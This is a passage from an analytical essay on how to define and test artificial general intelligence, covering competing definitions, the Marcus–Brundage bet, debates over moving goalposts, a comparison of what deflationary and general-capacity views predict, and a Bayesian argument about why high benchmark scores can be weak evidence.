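Other definitions compare a system's abilities with those of people. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems by breadth and performance. (Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind is not the Morris who led the study of memorization.) A "Competent" general system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better performance than anyone. The paper rates the Go program AlphaGo as "Virtuoso" but narrow, and language models of the time as only "Emerging," the lowest level of AGI.

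*Levels of AGI* rates models by their capabilities, regardless of the mechanisms behind them, so finding heuristics inside a model wouldn't change its level. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept the idea of levels but object to a simple choice between narrow and general, and propose five degrees of generality instead.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities drawn from a standard theory of human intelligence, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

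*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. GPT-5 would score zero if the ten scores were combined using a geometric mean, another standard average, which is the tenth root of their product. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent, however fast it is.

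Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid the problem by reporting a profile of ten faculties instead of one number. They would use private tasks to compare a system's performance in each faculty with that of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would test the whole system, including its tools. They admit that including the tools is a little like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. A harness that saves notes, for example, could raise a system's memory score.

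### Two imaginary systems

Suppose there are 1,000 possible tasks. One system, Archive, has 100 built-in skills and can't learn. Another, Learner, has ten of those skills but can learn any of the other 990 tasks in 20 rounds of practice. Each task lasts 100 rounds, and each successful round adds 0.01 to the score, so a perfect score is 1.

If all tasks have equal weight, Archive scores 1 on a tenth of them and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.10. Learner scores 1 on ten tasks and 0.8 on each of the other 990, since it fails for 20 rounds and then succeeds for 80. Its average is (10 + 990 × 0.8) / 1,000, or about 0.80.

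Legg and Hutter's weights can reverse this order. If Archive's 100 tasks have 10-bit descriptions and the other 900 have 20-bit descriptions, each of Archive's tasks counts 1,024 times as much as each of the others. Archive's score then rises to 0.99 of the maximum, and Learner's rises to only 0.82.

For the ten-ability test, suppose Archive earns full marks on every ability except reasoning about new problems and storing new memories. Learner earns full marks on those two and on two others.

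| Definition | Archive | Learner | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, equal weights | 0.10 | 0.80 | Learner |
| Legg and Hutter, Archive's tasks simpler | 0.99 | 0.82 | Archive |
| Chollet | Learns nothing | Learns 990 skills | Learner |
| *Levels of AGI*, before any practice | Broad, but can't learn | Can learn, but has ten skills | Archive on breadth, though neither is fully general |
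| Hendrycks and colleagues | 80% | 40% | Archive |

According to the deflationary view, current AI systems are much like Archive, so a test that Archive can win can't refute that view, however many subjects it covers. Only Learner has general capacity, defined at the start as the ability to handle new kinds of task, though Archive could still be the more useful product.

Real systems can also meet one definition of AGI and fail another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that AI systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim succeeded only under a definition based on performance at selected tasks. It failed under definitions based on a full range of abilities or on learning efficiency. Aguilera Briones was the only scorer. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025 and included a best score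 of 24% on an earlier ARC test, so the verdicts are out of date, although the definitions still conflict.

### Tests that researchers have proposed

AGI Society reviewed the claims by Huang and Brockman in September 2026 and compared GPT-6 Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted test for AGI. The proposed tests include the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. The Coffee Test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and the Employment Test is based on ordinary human jobs.

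Astra had taken few of these tests. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's results on newer benchmarks were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. AGI Society pointed out that the Navier–Stokes proof OpenAI announced came from a different, stronger model. Finding impressive abilities in several different systems doesn't show that any one system has them all.

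Marcus cited one of the proposed tests in his reply to Huang. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 to bet on ten tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected AI to succeed. The tasks, slightly shortened, are:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do much the same for a new novel.
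3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, also with little or no help.
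9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, again with little or no help.
10. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on at least eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI achieves this by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Judges acceptable to both will decide the outcome. Developers may adapt a system to each task, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems won't count.

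A system has to succeed at one or more of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks to reach eight, because there are only seven others. Almost no individual person could do that. Reaching eight would therefore be impressive, but a system that managed seven might still be more general than most people. The fourth task is the most relevant to general capacity because it requires learning something new. Archive could do several of the other tasks if its builders had chosen its skills well.

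### The argument that current systems already qualify

In an early 2026 *Nature* comment, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that language models already had general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for UC San Diego, they define it as breadth across domains and depth within them. Their definition doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like design or superhuman ability, since individual people lack some of these too.

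Chen and colleagues compared the evidence for general intelligence in machines with the evidence people accept for it in each other. They described three levels: ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad mathematics, and revolutionary discoveries. They thought models had reached the first two, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly all people.

Their position on learning conflicts directly with Chollet's. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion among philosophers, quotes their comparison of two chess masters who now play equally well, though one took ten years to reach mastery and the other took one. This shows that slow learning can lead to great skill. But general capacity concerns new tasks, and if both players took up Go, the faster learner would probably do better.

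Several philosophers replied in the same discussion. Tim Maudlin argued that behavior is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, because we know something about how each came to produce it. A shopper can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that people have stocked the shelves with imitations. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues shift their definition, starting from the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, then dismissing objections about physical action as biased toward humans. Kenny Easwaran questioned their assumption that humans have general intelligence at all.

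Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters. A correct answer is weaker evidence of general capacity if it may have been in the training data. But background knowledge can also strengthen the evidence, for example when researchers find the relevant mechanism inside a model or know that no one had published the answer.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and models as comparable black boxes. He argues that a language model's known mechanism, statistical token prediction, already explains its behavior, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to it. On this view, a machine would show general intelligence only through behavior that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain. That standard is too strict, because people would also fail it if we had a complete account of the brain's mechanisms. A more reasonable standard would be behavior that memorization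 and narrow heuristics can't explain, and researchers can test for that.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system that would produce it. If that is right, no benchmark score could show that AGI had arrived. To make the argument testable, a defender would have to name a specific task that it implies machines will never do.

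### Have the goalposts moved?

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AGI is a "constantly moving goalpost," because people change the criteria whenever machines master something that once seemed to require human intelligence. The complaint is often fair, since a critic who would accept no possible success as evidence isn't proposing a test.

But a test can also be easier to pass than anyone realized. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with Melanie Mitchell, discusses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to tiny movements by the questioner, and that it failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Using uninformed questioners made the test harder, but it was the right change.

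Critics can fairly replace a test that a machine has passed if they can identify a narrow way of passing it and show that the new test blocks it. The machine's success is not a sufficient reason on its own. Deep Blue showed that a system can play superb chess without general intelligence, so it was reasonable to drop chess as a criterion. ELIZA showed the same about short conversations. Critics should also give the stricter test to people, because general intelligence can't require passing a test that ordinary adults fail.

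Marcus's own criteria have become harder in some ways and easier in others. In a proposed bet with Elon Musk, Marcus (2022) required success on at least three of five tasks. The later bet requires eight of ten and adds prizewinning books and discoveries, but it leaves out cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which makes it easier for software. Enthusiasts can also make a test easier by choosing tasks they already know a model does well. Aguilera Briones raises this objection to definitions based on performance, since the person making the claim often picks the tasks.

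### What each view predicts

A test can decide between two views only if they predict different results. The table compares the three forms of the deflationary view with the rival claim that the model has general capacity. The last column lists results that could not decide between the views because the predictions are the same.

| Test | Software form | Heuristics form | Interpolation form | General capacity | Settles nothing |
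|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the harness | Ability stays with the harness, even with a weaker model | Same as general capacity | Same as general capacity | Ability stays with the model, given adequate memory and tools | The stronger model does better in every harness: the last three views all expect this |
| Control the training data | Little change if the harness stays the same | Failure on withheld cases that no learned heuristic covers | Failure on withheld cases unlike the remaining data | Success on withheld cases, perhaps after a few examples | Success on withheld cases that closely resemble the rest |
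| Enlarge the problem | Success as long as the software can divide up the work | A sharp drop where the heuristics stop working | A drop beyond the sizes in training | Occasional slips that add up gradually | Lower accuracy alone, without the pattern of errors |
| Intervene on an internal variable | Little effect on general ability | Changes limited to a narrow group of problems | No prediction | Consistent changes across many kinds of problem | Any result, for the interpolation form |
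| Learn a new domain from little experience | Failure unless programmers supply a method | Slow learning, with new heuristics for each domain | Fast learning only if the domain resembles training | Fast learning even if it doesn't | Fast learning in a domain that resembles training |

Swapping the harness can test only the software form of the claim. Astra's results already count against that form, because it did far better than its predecessor in the same minimal harness.

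Controlling the training data distinguishes the other views much better. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and Griffiths (2026) argue that AI systems have uneven abilities because the usual training data records people's behavior but doesn't reveal some of the mental processes behind it. They propose also training models on data about those processes. If this improved only the skills covered by the new data, the result would support the interpolation form. If it also improved unrelated skills, the model would have learned something more general.

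Some loss of accuracy is expected on larger problems, so researchers would have to examine the errors and let the system try each problem several times to distinguish slips from heuristics that don't cover the larger problems.

Intervening on an internal variable can show how much of a model's behavior depends on it, but that alone doesn't test the interpolation form of the claim, which is about which tasks the model can do. A general mechanism for addition would count against that form only if it also worked far from the training data.

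Learning a new domain is the most direct test of general capacity, but judging whether a domain is new requires knowing the training data. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that AI systems' reasoning still depended on how well their training data covered a subject, and that separating the two would take new ideas. Astra then learned the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its scores don't show whether the claim no longer held by September or Astra's training had covered such games better than outsiders could tell.

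### Why a high score can be weak evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change someone's mind. Let G be the claim that a model has general capacity and D the deflationary view, and assume for simplicity that one of them is true. After a high score,

P(G | high) = P(high | G) × P(G) / [P(high | G) × P(G) + P(high | D) × P(D)].

The following numbers are invented. An observer starts out 40% confident in G and 60% confident in D. The first test is a popular exam with plenty of similar practice material. A model with general capacity would have a 95% chance of a high score, but a model that relied on its training would also have a 90% chance. If the score is high, the observer's confidence in G becomes

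0.95 × 0.40 / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.38 / 0.92, or about 41%.

The observer has learned almost nothing about which view is right, even if the exam is very difficult and the score is a record. A low score would have been more informative, because its probability is 5% under G and 10% under D. It would have lowered confidence in G to 0.02 / 0.08, or 25%.

The second test uses a kind of task unlike any published before. The chance of a high score is now 70% under G and 10% under D. Starting again from 40%, a high score raises the observer's confidence in G to 0.28 / 0.34, or about 82%. A low score reduces it to 0.12 / 0.66, or about 18%.

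One high score on the second kind of test is stronger evidence than ten high scores on exams like the first. Those ten would raise confidence only to about 53%, even if the results were independent, and in practice they wouldn't be, since the same training could explain them all.

The calculation also shows how explaining a result afterwards can shield a view from evidence. Suppose a skeptic says before the second test that D gives the model a 10% chance of success, then says after the model succeeds that D made success 90% likely. The skeptic's confidence in D will hardly change, but only because the skeptic replaced the prediction. A defender who dismisses a failure as a formatting problem likewise shields the claim of general capacity.

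### What each side should commit to

Marcus and Brundage wrote down their threshold, deadline, cost limits and method of judging before they knew the outcome. Anyone using a test to settle the argument about general capacity should do the same and also state how likely each result is under each view.

A defender should specify whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with a particular harness, how much practice, computing and human help the system may have, and which failures would count against the claim. A skeptic should specify which form of the deflationary view they are defending. For the interpolation form, they should provide a measure of how similar the test is to the training data. For the heuristics form, they should list the cases where they expect the heuristics to fail. Both should agree on how many attempts to allow and give people the same test under the same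 conditions, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

To test for general capacity, researchers might invent 40 small domains after a model's training has ended, such as card games with strange scoring and simulated chemistry with made-up laws. Suppose that ordinary adults learn an average of 30 of them, with 50 trials in each. A defender of the view that the model has general capacity predicts that it will learn at least 28, given a notebook and the same number of trials. A skeptic predicts that it will learn no more than 12, mostly the ones closest to its training data. They agree that a result from 13 to 27 will count for neither side. The company that trained the model would have to measure how similar each domain is to the training data, or let an auditor do so.
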